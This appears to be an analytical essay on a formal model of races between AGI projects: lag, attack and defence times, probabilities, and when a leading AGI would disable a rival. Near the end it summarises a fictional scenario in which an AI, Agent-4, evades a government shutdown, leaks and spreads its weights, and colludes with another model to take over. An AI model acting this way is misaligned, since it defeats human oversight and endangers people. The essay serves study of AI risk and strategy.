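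The leader also gains if both systems wait. If each spends 10 extra days in takeoff and then works three times as fast, the attack takes 10 days and the defence takes 1. The extra takeoff time cancels out, but the follower is still 15 days behind, so its defence comes 6 days too late. A rule that makes every developer test for longer therefore leaves the outcome unchanged only if the systems do not improve much during the tests.

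### Computing power as months of lag

Computing power is fairly easy to convert into a lag if one assumes that it grows at a steady rate. If the leader's computing power doubles every D months, a follower with 1/r as much has what the leader had

D · log₂(r)

months earlier. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a follower with half the leader's computing power would be six months behind.

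The lag between two AI projects depends on the chips each project can use. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, a fivefold advantage that corresponds to almost 14 months. But many companies share the American chips. In the group's scenario, China concentrates 10% of the world's computing power in one national project, while the leading US company has 15–20%. This 1.5-fold to twofold advantage corresponds to three and a half to six months, close to the group's forecast of a three-to-six-month lag.

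I wouldn't read much into this agreement, because the same formula does badly on a case we can check. The AI Futures Project put DeepSeek's share of the world's computing power at barely 1% and OpenAI's at 5–10%. With those shares, the formula puts DeepSeek 14 to 20 months behind, but the US government's evaluation of DeepSeek's 2026 model found a lag of about eight months. The difference could arise because the shares are older than the evaluation, but a likelier explanation is that DeepSeek gets much of its progress through diffusion. The formula is probably better suited to a follower that can't copy the leader.

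The conversion also depends on the date. The AI Futures Project expects poorly enforced chip controls to give the United States a slight lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030, as China learns to make its own chips. It thinks strict enforcement could preserve a strong lead until 2035 or later. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, if both countries pause, the capability gap stays constant but the follower's chips keep accumulating, so the time it would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

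Once both AGIs exist, computing power determines how many copies each can run, and so how quickly each can do the digital part of an attack or defence. A chip shortage that affects only the follower therefore lengthens the lag and, later, the time the follower's defence takes.

Energy and other materials matter only if a shortage of them holds a project back. Wu expects physical limits to give rivals time to catch up, and points out that the Go-playing program AlphaGo needed more than 164,000 watts in 2016, against about 20 for a human brain. This roughly 8,000-fold difference can't be converted into days without knowing how much power is available. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to run short of chips before electricity, at least through 2028. If so, a new power station would not shorten any of the durations.

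### More projects and sudden jumps

If more projects are trying to build an AGI, the second AGI will probably follow the first sooner. Sudden jumps in capability have the opposite effect. For example, suppose AGI requires one more breakthrough, and each project has the same small chance of making it every month, so a project working alone would need a year on average. With two projects, the second still needs a year on average after the first succeeds, however close they were before. With five projects, one of the remaining four succeeds after another three months on average.

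The example assumes that the projects make their discoveries independently. Wu argues that they draw on the same published science and can learn from leaks, so other projects would probably repeat a breakthrough soon. If so, the lag would be shorter than in the example, even with only two projects.

Extra projects also make the leader's task harder. The leader has to divide its resources among more targets, which lengthens AT, and it must beat every rival to become dominant. In an appendix, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each rival its own attack and defence times and each pair of AGIs its own lag. A leader that needs 6 days to attack easily beats a rival 60 days behind, but another rival that is 2 days behind and needs 3 days to defend itself survives.

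The leader must also prepare a separate attack on each rival if their weaknesses differ, whereas a single method might defeat all rivals built in the same way. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not conclude that more projects would make humanity safer overall. Each additional project also makes it harder to agree not to build AGI, or to find and disable a dangerous system before its release.

### Theft, openness and headwind

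A follower that steals the trained weights of the leader's finished AGI can skip most of the work that separated the two projects. The new lag is the time from the start of the leader's takeoff until the stolen copy is running. If that takes 2 days, a 60-day lag shrinks to 2 days. With an attack time of 6 days and a defence time of 3 days, the follower then survives with one day to spare.

But the thief doesn't get the leader's computing power. If it has half as many chips and therefore needs 6 days for its defence, it loses by 2 days. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals both finished models and research secrets but never closes the gap, mainly because it has less computing power. This is a forecast of how well a country can keep up, but in an LAD race, a single successful theft at the right moment could matter more.

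A stolen copy might also be easy to attack, since the leader could look for its weaknesses by examining itself. If the copy keeps the leader's goals, the two systems may prefer to cooperate, giving the leader an ally inside the competing project. An estimate that only reduces LT would leave out these possibilities.

Publishing a model helps rivals without any theft. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects open models to help adversaries of the United States keep pace in certain areas of AI research. But openness can also help the publisher. *Why Open Source?* (2026) models developers who get bug fixes, technical improvements and better recruits by opening their AI models, which also gives competitors access. The lag changes by the difference between the two sides' gains in time. If openness brings the leader's AGI forward by 10 days and the follower's by 40, a 60-day lag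 shrinks to 30 days. If the leader gains more than the follower, the lag grows.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat Bostrom's "headwind" facing the leading project as an argument about lag time. Human organisations become less efficient as they grow, and their members leak secrets, as happens at AI companies today. According to the AI Futures Project, a leader could prevent some leaks by isolating its staff on a military base without phones, but many of them would quit, which would slow the leader down.

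Bostrom expects an AI system to have less of this trouble because its parts can share the same goals. The headwind might therefore weaken just as AI takes over the leader's research. If so, a lag measured between human-run companies would be an underestimate. Even a follower that learns of a better method may need a long time to change its equipment and design. Wu accepts much of this but argues that rivals can make progress without copying, and that the leader may eventually improve very slowly.

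### When both sides slow down

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show that a factor affecting both AGIs equally can still change who wins, so it can't be ignored the way the model ignores takeoff time. In their example, AT is 100, DT is 50 and LT is 51, so the leader wins by one. If both sides have fewer resources and need 50% longer for everything, AT becomes 150 and DT becomes 75. LT is still 51, so the follower now survives by 24.

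They stop at this example, but one can derive a general rule from their inequality. Suppose a shortage multiplies both attack time and defence time by k and leaves the lag alone. The leader wins when

k · AT < LT + k · DT

Subtracting k · DT from both sides gives

k(AT − DT) < LT

A common slowdown therefore helps the follower whenever attack takes longer than defence, because it increases the difference between the two times until that difference exceeds the lag. The outcome changes when k reaches LT / (AT − DT). For an attack time of 6 days, a defence time of 3 days and a lag of 60 days, this threshold is 60 / (6 − 3) = 20. The next table gives times in days from the end of the leader's takeoff.

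| k | Attack ready | Defence ready | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day 6 | day 63 | Leader wins by 57 days |
| 10 | day 60 | day 90 | Leader wins by 30 days |
| 20 | day 120 | day 120 | Turning point |
| 30 | day 180 | day 150 | Follower survives by 30 days |

A 20-fold slowdown would be hard for any restriction to achieve, since it would have to turn a six-day attack into a four-month one. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, the turning point is only 1.02, so a slowdown of just over 2% would have been enough. Limits on resources look very effective in their example because the two sides were almost level at the start.

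If attack is quicker than defence, slowing both sides by the same factor k only widens the leader's winning margin, because AT − DT is negative and multiplying it by k makes it more negative. With an attack time of 3 days, a defence time of 6 days and a lag of 60 days, the leader wins by 63 days at normal speed and by 120 days if both sides are 20 times slower. If attack and defence take equally long, the leader wins by exactly the lag, whatever the slowdown.

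If a slowdown by a factor of k affects only the attack, the leader wins when k · AT < LT + DT. If it affects only the defence, the leader wins when AT < LT + k · DT. The table compares three races for any k above 1.

| AT, DT and LT in days | Both slower | Only the attack slower | Only the defence slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 60 | Follower survives if k is above 20 | Follower survives if k is above 10.5 | Leader always wins |
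| 3, 6, 60 | Leader always wins | Follower survives if k is above 22 | Leader always wins |
| 30, 3, 15 | Follower always survives | Follower always survives | Leader wins if k is above 5 |

Most real restrictions will fall between these cases. An AGI that loses its internet connection can still repair its own software but may be unable to reach its rival. Suppose the attack in the first of these races takes 12 times as long and the defence only twice as long. The attack then takes 72 days and the defence is ready on day 66, so the follower survives with 6 days to spare. If both had taken 12 times as long, the leader would have won by 24 days. The shifting balance in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models is another reason not to use the same k for both sides.

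The rule also depends on the lag staying the same. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume this in their example, but later in the draft they write that limiting access to resources would slow AGI research generally. If a restriction slows the follower's research before the follower has an AGI, the lag grows too. If all three durations in their example become 50% longer, the attack takes 150 and the defence is ready at 151.5, so the leader still wins. Multiplying every duration by the same number never changes the winner. A restriction helps the follower only if it slows existing AGIs much more than it slows the project trying to build the next one.

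### Delays that more capability does not shorten

A speed-up means a slowdown factor k below 1, so it helps the leader whenever attack takes longer than defence. If both tasks could become arbitrarily fast, even a follower one day behind would lose, but stages with a fixed length limit how fast the tasks can become.

In the earlier example with invented stages, a follower survives if it is less than 50 days behind when people do the work. This limit falls to 12 days if AI does the digital parts 20 times as fast. Further speed-ups could lower it only to 10 days, because the attack would still take 40 days and the defence 30 even if the digital work took no time.

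On the defender's side, *Core Collapse*, a model of AI and computer security by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, identifies how slowly institutions repair known flaws as an important variable. The AI Futures Project's takeoff forecast includes a similar limit on research. In it, a workforce 1,000 times larger, with every member as good as the best human researchers, makes progress only 25 times faster, because the researchers share the same computing power for experiments. Dividing a duration by the size of an AGI's workforce would therefore greatly exaggerate the speedup.

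### When equal times have different causes

Two obstacles can add the same number of days to an attack but leave the leader in very different positions. Suppose an attack that normally takes 6 days takes 72, either because the AGI is offline or because it has too few chips. After 24 days at a twelfth of the normal speed, the AGI has done two days' worth of work. If the offline AGI then gets online, it needs only four more days and attacks on day 28. The AGI that needs more chips may have no comparably quick way to speed up. An attack time of 72 days is therefore a reasonable estimate for the AGI that lacks chips, but for the offline AGI it depends on how reliably the barrier around its network holds.

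Gan's catch-up times raise the same problem over longer periods. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that starts with a catch-up time of 12 months needs 13.5 months if its own research becomes 25% slower, and 13.3 months if the growth of its research capacity halves. Although these times are close, the slowdown takes full effect immediately, while the effect of halved growth accumulates. At Gan's growth rates, after ten months of halved growth the follower has 25% less research capacity than it would otherwise have, and after two years it has 50% less. Halving growth would therefore be the stronger restriction for a follower with further to go. Halving diffusion raises the catch-up time more than either restriction in this example, to 14.9 months.

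The same ambiguity applies to the lag. According to *Against racing to AGI*, a country that races has reason to avoid slowing its own AI development and to slow its competitors. Finishing a month sooner and delaying the rival by a month each add a month to LT, so they are equivalent in the LAD model. But finishing sooner leaves the leader a month less to make its system safe, while sabotaging the rival may provoke a response long before either side has AGI.

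## Put probabilities on the times

Nobody knows whether an attack on a rival AGI would take six days or six months, so anyone who uses the LAD model has to work with probabilities. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways to turn uncertain durations into a probability of a unipolar outcome. One requires only judgements about which durations are longer than others, while the other requires a probability distribution for each duration.

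### Probabilities for the six orders

Someone might expect the second AGI to follow the first by months, think that attack and defence will each take days, and guess that defence will take about half as long as attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that this person might assign the following probabilities.

| Order, longest first | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LT, AT, DT | 70% | Leader wins |
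| LT, DT, AT | 20% | Leader wins |
| DT, AT, LT | 1% | Leader wins |
| DT, LT, AT | 1% | Leader wins |
| AT, LT, DT | 4% | Depends on the amounts |
| AT, DT, LT | 4% | Depends on the amounts |

The first four rows add up to 92%, so the probability of a unipolar outcome is between 92% and 100%, depending on how often the leader also wins when attack takes longest. If the leader won a quarter of those cases, the probability would be 94%.

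Nearly all of this minimum comes from the judgement that the lag is probably longer than the attack. The three orders in which it is longer have a total probability of 91%. This person's beliefs about defence add only one percentage point.

The method is much less useful when attack probably takes longest. In the draft's example with an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, suppose each number is a best guess with a standard deviation of 5. Attack is then almost certain to take longest, so the minimum is practically zero, while the second method gives the leader a 55% chance.

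### A distribution for each duration

The second method calculates the probability that the margin, LT + DT − AT, is positive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that each duration has a normal distribution, or bell curve, so about two thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two.

For the second race, they give the lag a mean of 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The mean margin is

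15 + 3 − 30 = −12 days

If the three durations are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add up. This includes attack time, even though the margin subtracts it, because being unsure about the attack also makes the margin less certain. The standard deviation of the margin is therefore

√(3² + 3² + 1²) = √19 ≈ 4.36 days

The leader wins if its margin is above zero. Zero is 2.75 standard deviations above the mean margin, so the probability of a win is about 0.3%. In the first race, with means of 60, 6 and 3 and standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1, a unipolar outcome is practically certain by the same calculation.

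The 0.3% depends heavily on how precise the estimates are. A standard deviation of 3 days means being 95% sure that the lag will be between about 9 and 21 days, which is very confident for two systems that don't exist yet. Doubling all three standard deviations raises the leader's chance to 8%, and tripling them raises it to 18%. The first race hardly changes, because even with tripled standard deviations its mean margin of 57 days is almost six standard deviations above zero.

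### Causes that affect both attack and defence

Adding the squares in this way is correct only if knowing one duration would not help us predict the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give reasons to doubt this. They expect a missing internet connection to slow both attack and defence, and a very advanced AGI to be quick at both. Project planners face the same problem because, according to Vose Software's *Correlation with project schedule risk analysis*, task durations in a project are often strongly correlated.

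Suppose the means are 10 days for the lag, 20 for the attack and 8 for the defence, with standard deviations of 3, 8 and 8. The mean margin is −2 days. If ρ is the correlation between attack time and defence time, and the lag is independent of both, the standard deviation of the margin is

√(3² + 8² + 8² − 2ρ · 8 · 8)

| Correlation of AT and DT | Standard deviation of the margin | Chance of a unipolar outcome |
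|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.7 days | 43% |
| 0.9 | 4.7 days | 33% |

When the correlation is high, if the attack takes a week longer than expected, the defence usually takes about a week longer too, so the two delays nearly cancel. The margin then stays closer to its mean, which favours the follower here. If the mean lag were 14 days instead of 10, the mean margin would be +2 days, and the same correlation would raise the leader's chance from 57% to 67%.

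The effect is reversed for durations that the model adds together. Ignoring a positive correlation between two quantities makes their sum look less variable than it is, according to a textbook chapter on simulation from Texas A&M. A cause that lengthens both the lag and the defence therefore makes the margin more uncertain.

The cancellation is also weaker if the shared cause multiplies both durations instead of adding the same number of days to each. Suppose the only uncertainty about attack and defence is a common factor with a standard deviation of 40%. The standard deviation is then 8 days for the attack and only 3.2 days for the defence. Treating them as independent gives the leader a 41% chance, and treating them as perfectly correlated gives 36%.

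Correlation coefficients are hard to guess, so it is often easier to list the possible causes and work out the race for each. Suppose the follower is 5 days behind, an attack takes 10 days and a defence takes 4. Without a network connection, both take three times as long.

| | Attack ready | Defence ready | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both AGIs have a connection | day 10 | day 9 | Follower survives |
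| Neither has a connection | day 30 | day 17 | Follower survives |
| Only the leader has a connection | day 10 | day 17 | Leader wins |
| Only the follower has a connection | day 30 | day 9 | Follower survives |

If there is an even chance that AGIs will have network access, treating the two durations as independent makes all four rows equally likely, so the leader wins a quarter of the time. But if both AGIs always work under the same conditions, only the first two rows are possible and the leader never wins. Which assumption is better depends on whether the two projects have similar security. Attack time depends on the leader's project and defence time on the follower's, so a cause that affects only one project does not make the durations correlated.

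### Durations cannot be negative

A normal distribution has no lower limit, so it gives some probability to negative durations. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge this and think it is safe to ignore unless one needs extremely precise predictions. That is reasonable for their two races, where even the least certain duration has a mean three standard deviations above zero.

A normal distribution is less reasonable for the example with a mean defence time of 8 days and a standard deviation of 8 days, because it gives a 16% chance that the follower's defence time is negative. NLR, a US energy laboratory, warns users of its modelling software that a normal distribution for a cost can likewise produce negative values.

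One alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration is normally distributed. It never goes below zero and has a long tail of high values. It also matches how people tend to be unsure about unfamiliar tasks, where an estimate could as easily be half the true value as double it. In the example, using lognormal distributions with the same means and standard deviations for all three durations lowers the leader's chance only from 43% to about 40%.

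The choice of distribution matters more when the uncertainty is wider. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gave a median of mid-2032 for the full automation of coding, with a 10th percentile in mid-2027 and a 90th in 2085. The AI Futures Project has since shortened its forecasts a lot, but the lopsided shape is typical. A normal distribution with the same median and 90th percentile would have a standard deviation of 41 years and imply a 44% chance that full automation had already happened when Lifland made the forecast. A lognormal distribution that starts at the beginning of 2026 and has the same median and 90th percentile puts the 10th percentile in autumn 2026, less than a year before Lifland's.

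Sums and differences of lognormal variables have no simple formula, so the race has to be simulated. A computer draws a lag, an attack time and a defence time at random from their distributions, checks who wins, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that the leader wins estimates the probability of a unipolar outcome. The AI Futures Project's model also uses random draws. Simulation makes it easy to include causes that affect several times at once. For example, the computer can first draw whether the AGIs have network access, then draw durations that fit that case.

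### Uncertain times and luck in the fight

All these probabilities come from not knowing the durations. In the LAD model, anyone who learned the exact durations would know who wins. A real attack might also depend on luck, so that even someone who knew every duration to the hour could not be sure of the result. (What the AGIs themselves know is a separate question, which affects whether they choose to fight.)

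Uncertainty about how long an attack takes and uncertainty about luck can give the same probability of winning one fight but very different probabilities of winning several. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of beating each of five similar rivals. If the only uncertainty is how long the attack takes, and the same attack works on every rival, the leader has an 80% chance of beating all five. If the uncertainty is about luck, and each fight is independent, the chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

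Models do not always keep the two apart. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives the leading country a probability of victory of

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its advantage in capability and σ is uncertainty about the technology. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build, but in the formula it works like luck. It has large effects. If two equally capable countries face each other and one races while the other pauses, the racer wins 82% of the time when σ is 0.1 and 68% when σ is 0.2. But people can be very unsure about a technology that in fact always rewards the more capable side. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024), a model of two groups that negotiate under the threat of war, includes both kinds of uncertainty. Relative strength determines each group's chance of winning, and the strengths themselves are uncertain.

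### Give the leader a chance instead of a certainty

A contest success function can add luck to the LAD model. The simplest version keeps the margin M and replaces the all-or-nothing rule with

leader's chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−κM))

When the attack and the defence are ready at the same moment, the leader's chance is 50%. Each day of margin multiplies its odds by e^κ. The times make no difference if κ is zero, and the formula gives the original rule when κ is very large. The table uses an invented κ of 0.2 per day, so each day raises the odds by 22%.

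| Chance of a unipolar outcome | First race | Second race |
|---|---|---|
| Known times, no luck | 100% | 0% |
| Uncertain times, no luck | Almost 100% | 0.3% |
| Known times, luck | Almost 100% | 8% |
| Uncertain times, luck | Almost 100% | 11% |

The last row averages the leader's chance of winning over all the margins that the distributions allow. In the second race, luck matters much more than uncertainty about the times, but this depends entirely on κ.

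Gan applies a function of this kind to the dates on which AI labs finish their takeoffs, with a κ of 0.075 per month. A lab that finishes a year before two equal rivals then wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three finish together. Gan fitted this κ to an assumed racing speed, and the prize is commercial leadership, which a late lab can still win because customers can switch. With the same κ, the leader's chance would be 54% in the first LAD race and 49% in the second. The figure for the first race is far too low, because the leader attacks before the follower can begin its defence. A κ for attacks between AGIs would have to be based on evidence about attacks.

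Some contest success functions give each side's share of a prize rather than its probability of winning. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) calculate firms' shares from the time each has spent in the race. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) also treats the result as a share, with winner-take-all as a special case. The difference matters for polarity because both firms survive if the leader gets 60% of a market, but the outcome is more likely than not to be unipolar if the leader has a 60% chance of permanently disabling its rival.

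### Replace the margin with resources

The repair that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein sketch is more ambitious, since it replaces the margin with each side's resources at the moment of the attack. As an alternative to the ratio formula, C1^m / (C1^m + C2^m), they mention one that uses the difference:

1 / (1 + e^(k(C2 − C1)))

Economists call the ratio formula a Tullock function. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) explains that multiplying both sides' resources by the same number doesn't change the chances under this formula. With the difference formula, the chances stay the same if you add the same amount to both sides' resources.

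The choice matters a lot during a takeoff. Suppose both sides' resources double every six months and the follower is always six months behind. In the table, m and k are both 1.

| Months | Leader's resources | Follower's resources | Leader's chance, ratio | Leader's chance, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 73% |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 67% | 88% |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 67% | 98% |

With the ratio formula, a constant lag gives a constant chance of winning as long as growth is steady. If resources double every D months, a leader that is L months ahead has odds of

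2^(mL/D)

so the odds grow exponentially with the lag, as they do in Gan's model. With the difference formula, the leader becomes almost certain to win while the lag stays the same, which is closer to Bostrom's view that a six-month lead becomes decisive late in a takeoff. Faster growth can have a similar effect with the ratio formula. If the doubling time fell to one month, a six-month lead would be worth odds of 64 to 1.

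Unlike the original model, both formulas ignore that defence may be easier than attack. In the second race, the leader attacks after 30 days of preparation, when the follower has had 15. If resources are proportional to preparation time, the ratio formula with m at 1 gives the leader a 67% chance of success. But the follower needed only three days to defend itself, so it should be much safer than that.

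A more general formula can correct this. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, gives each contestant a score of

b + a · x^r

where x is effort, and a contestant's chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. The number a measures how effective the contestant's effort is, r how strongly extra effort counts, and b is a "headstart", which gives the contestant some chance even if it makes no effort. This headstart has nothing to do with the lag.

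In the second race, an attack takes ten times as long as a defence, so one could count each day of defence as ten days of attack. With r at 1 and no headstarts, the leader then scores 30 and the follower 150, and the leader's chance falls from 67% to 17%. In the first race, the follower has had no time to prepare when the attack comes, so with no headstart it is certain to lose, as in the original model. If its human engineers had already built protections equivalent to six days of the leader's work, both sides would score 6 and have an even chance.

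The original model needs three numbers, and this version needs several more: how quickly each side's resources grow, how effective they are in attack and in defence, how much protection exists beforehand, and how strongly an advantage affects the outcome. Yu proves which general assumptions about a contest lead to the formula, but the proof does not give values for a, b and r. One could try to estimate them for ordinary wars from past battles, but there are no past battles between AGIs, so anyone who adopts the formula has to guess each value and check how much the answer changes under different guesses.

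## Add the contestants' decisions

A leader that could attack in time may still prefer to leave its rival alone. In the simple LAD model it always attacks, so the chance of a unipolar outcome equals the chance that an attack would succeed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein separate these probabilities by giving each AGI beliefs and preferences. They assume that an AGI maximises expected utility, meaning that it weights the value of each possible outcome by how likely it thinks it is, and chooses the action with the highest total.

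### When a probable win is not worth attempting

In the first version the roles are still fixed. The leader can attack or pursue its other goals, and the follower can defend or pursue its other goals. An attack succeeds if AT < LT + DT or if the follower never defends. Call the leader's own estimate of this chance p. The leader attacks if

p · u(win) + (1 − p) · u(fail) > u(no attack)

Only the differences between these utilities matter. Let G be how much better winning is than not attacking, and C how much worse failing is. The leader then attacks if

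p > C / (C + G)

Suppose the leader has a 75% chance of winning if it attacks, and would gain 10 by winning and lose 40 by failing. The expected value of attacking is 0.75 · 10 − 0.25 · 40 = −2.5, so the leader holds back. It would attack only if its chance of winning were above 40/50, or 80%. If the loss from failing were only 5, a chance above one third would be enough.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect G to be much larger than C. Winning removes a rival that could obstruct everything the leader wants. A failed attack wastes resources, but it leaves the leader about where it started unless it leads to retaliation or the loss of trade. Doing nothing is also risky, because the follower might overtake the leader and attack it later. They conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

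| Cost of failing, compared with the gain from winning | The leader attacks if its chance is above |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 80% |
| 11.5 times | 92% |

The conclusion holds for a leader that is confident of winning, but not for one that expects to lose. In the draft's example, where the leader's chance is at least 92%, the loss from failing would have to be more than 11.5 times the gain from winning to deter it. With a lag of about 15 days, an attack time of about 30 and a defence time of about 3, the leader's chance was 0.3%. A loss equal to 0.3% of the gain would then deter it, and the wasted effort alone might be that large. "Almost always" therefore also requires that attacks usually beat defences, and the draft makes only a provisional case that they do.

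Nuclear strategists use similar arithmetic. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the prize that would make a first strike worthwhile as

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D the damage if that fails, and I a cost paid either way. With π at 50% and I at 1, raising D from 10 to 100 raises the necessary prize from 12 to 102. The paper argues that a race to AGI has no such protection, because the loser can't strike back. In the LAD model, too, a successful attack leaves the victim unable to retaliate, so any deterrent has to come from the attacks that fail or from third parties.

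### The follower's choice, and what the leader knows

If the leader attacks, the follower loses everything unless it has chosen to defend and the defence is ready in time. If q is the chance of an attack and s the chance that a defence would be ready in time, and the two are independent, defending raises the follower's chance of survival by q · s. With q at 50% and s at 4%, the increase is two percentage points, so the follower should defend if doing so means giving up less than 2% of what its survival is worth.

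Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein likewise expect followers to defend even when the odds are poor. The benefit is a product of s and q, so halving either has the same effect, although they say the decision is more sensitive to s. A follower that is 60 days behind a leader with a six-day attack has almost no reason to defend, because s is practically zero.

To predict the outcome, we now need both our own beliefs about the durations and the AGIs' beliefs, which determine what they do. Suppose we think an attack would succeed in 70% of cases, and the follower always defends. The table shows how the result depends on the leader's information.

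| What the leader knows | It needs a chance above 80% | It needs a chance above 60% |
|---|---|---|
| The exact durations | Attacks only when it would win: 70% unipolar | The same |
| Only that its chance is 70% | Never attacks: 0% unipolar | Always attacks: 70% unipolar, 30% failed attacks |

Ignorance can't make a unipolar outcome more likely here, since a fully informed leader already wins every race it could win. But ignorance can cause attacks that fail, and people might be caught up in the resulting war.

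Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend keeping AGIs ignorant of each other's capabilities. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes a similar result from an earlier race model, where developers who know too much about a rival's progress skimp on safety and make catastrophe more likely. Political scientists often argue the opposite, that states fight because they lack information about each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that information prevents wars by helping the two sides strike a bargain, and they assume AGIs can't strike one.

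### Let both sides attack

In the next version, either AGI may attack, defend or do neither. Start the clock when the leader's takeoff ends. The follower finishes its takeoff at LT and can attack at LT + AT, while the leader's defence is ready at DT. The follower's attack therefore succeeds against a leader that defends itself if

AT + LT < DT

The lag now gives a defending leader more time. Suppose the lag is 5 days, an attack takes 10 and a defence takes 20. The follower can attack on day 15, before the leader's defence is ready on day 20. But the leader could have attacked on day 10, when the follower had no defence. The follower can beat a defending leader only if AT + LT < DT. Attack is then faster than defence, so the leader would have won by attacking. A follower can therefore win only if the leader passes up a certain victory or neither attacks nor defends.

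Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still expect the follower to defend, because if it prepares an attack and the leader strikes first, it has no defence and loses everything. They expect the leader to attack because a failed attack and a successful defence both leave it with a hostile rival, so the worst result of attacking is about as good as the best result of defending. They conclude that letting the AGIs choose their roles changes little.

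Both arguments have exceptions. If a failed attack would leave the leader much worse off than a successful defence, a cautious leader may prefer to defend. If the follower's defence would come too late anyway, a strike by the leader would destroy the follower whether it chose to attack or defend, so the risk of being struck first is no reason for it to prefer defence. The follower's choice matters only if the leader doesn't strike, and then attacking a careless leader might be worthwhile.

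A state that is behind may also have weapons that don't depend on AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that such a state might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. The danger would be greatest if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The condition AT + LT < DT would then be far too strict, because the follower could strike without waiting for its own AGI.

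### When neither AGI knows who is ahead

So far we have assumed that each AGI knows its position in the race. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein drop this assumption by giving the lag a sign, positive if an AGI is ahead of its rival and negative if it is behind. In their example, an AGI is certain that the gap is six months but only 50% confident that it is ahead, so it assigns 50% probability to a lag of +6 months and 50% to −6 months.

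They expect such an AGI to be more cautious because its attack is less likely to succeed, and because it is more likely to be attacked, which makes a defence more valuable.

The second reason depends on the durations. We can add an attack time of two months and a defence time of one month to their example. If the AGI is behind, its rival attacks in month 2, counting from the end of the rival's takeoff, but the AGI's own defence is not ready until month 7. If the AGI is ahead, either a defence or an attack that disables the rival would keep it safe. In either position, defending protects the AGI no better than attacking. With a 15-day gap, a 30-day attack and a 3-day defence, a defence would be ready in time from either position, so the argument works.

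The first reason still applies to the six-month gap. Suppose winning gains 10, failing loses 40, defending loses nothing, and the rival attacks with probability q and otherwise defends.

| Position | Rival's choice | Attacking instead of defending |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Either | Gains 10 |
| Behind | Attacks | Makes no difference, since the AGI loses everything |
| Behind | Defends | Costs 40 |

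Since the AGI is ahead half the time, attacking is better if

0.5 · 10 > 0.5 · (1 − q) · 40

which is true if q is above 75%. An AGI that knew it was six months ahead would attack whatever failure cost, because it could not fail. Uncertainty about position can hold it back, but only in combination with a costly failure. If failing cost less than 10, the AGI would attack whatever it expected its rival to do.

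### More rivals, and a scenario with three companies

To become dominant, the leader has to satisfy AT < LT + DT against every rival. If it has an independent 90% chance of beating each one, its chance of beating them all is 81% with two rivals and 73% with three. A leader that requires at least an 80% chance of success would attack two rivals but not three.

More rivals also mean more possible attackers and more parties that could punish a failed attack, but an AGI still needs only one defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect a large number of rivals to favour defence, particularly if nobody knows who is ahead. For simplicity, they assume that the attacker values all outcomes in which it survives alongside others equally. A real leader might be satisfied with disabling its closest rival, which would make an attack more attractive than it is in their calculation.

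The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a race of this kind. A fictional US company, OpenBrain, is one month ahead of two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. A Chinese company is more than six months behind until it steals OpenBrain's model.

The scenario gives no attack or defence times, so suppose that an attack on one rival takes 20 days and a defence takes 5. OpenBrain's AGI would have its attack on a single rival ready on day 20, 15 days before the rival's defence was ready on day 35. If it had to prepare two different attacks one after the other, the second would come on day 40, five days too late.

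In the scenario, the leading AI, Agent-4, never gets to make such an attack, because its developer's staff find evidence that it is misaligned and the US government orders a shutdown. By then, Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and has allied itself with the Chinese model. It later spreads its weights around the world and gains influence over several countries' weapons. The two allies put their chance of taking over at 10% and expect it to fall as Elaris's aligned model improves, so they offer that model a deal in which they get three quarters of space and leave the Earth alone.

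The decision rule explains this choice well, since an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would prefer a secure 75% to a 10% chance of everything. The other side gets such good terms because the aligned model wants to avoid the deaths that a war would cause. But this is one imagined scenario, and its author also thought it plausible that the deal would break down, choosing the peaceful version largely because it was easier to work out. Kokotajlo, who leads the group, found the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic.

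### Expectations, promises and repeated encounters

One reader of the draft pointed out that it does not check for Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices that neither side could improve on by changing only its own. The six-month example has two. Both AGIs attack if each expects the other to attack, and both defend if each expects the other to defend. The durations and utilities are the same in both, so they do not determine the outcome by themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let the user enter each AGI's belief about the other, but their method does not ensure that these beliefs match what the other would do.

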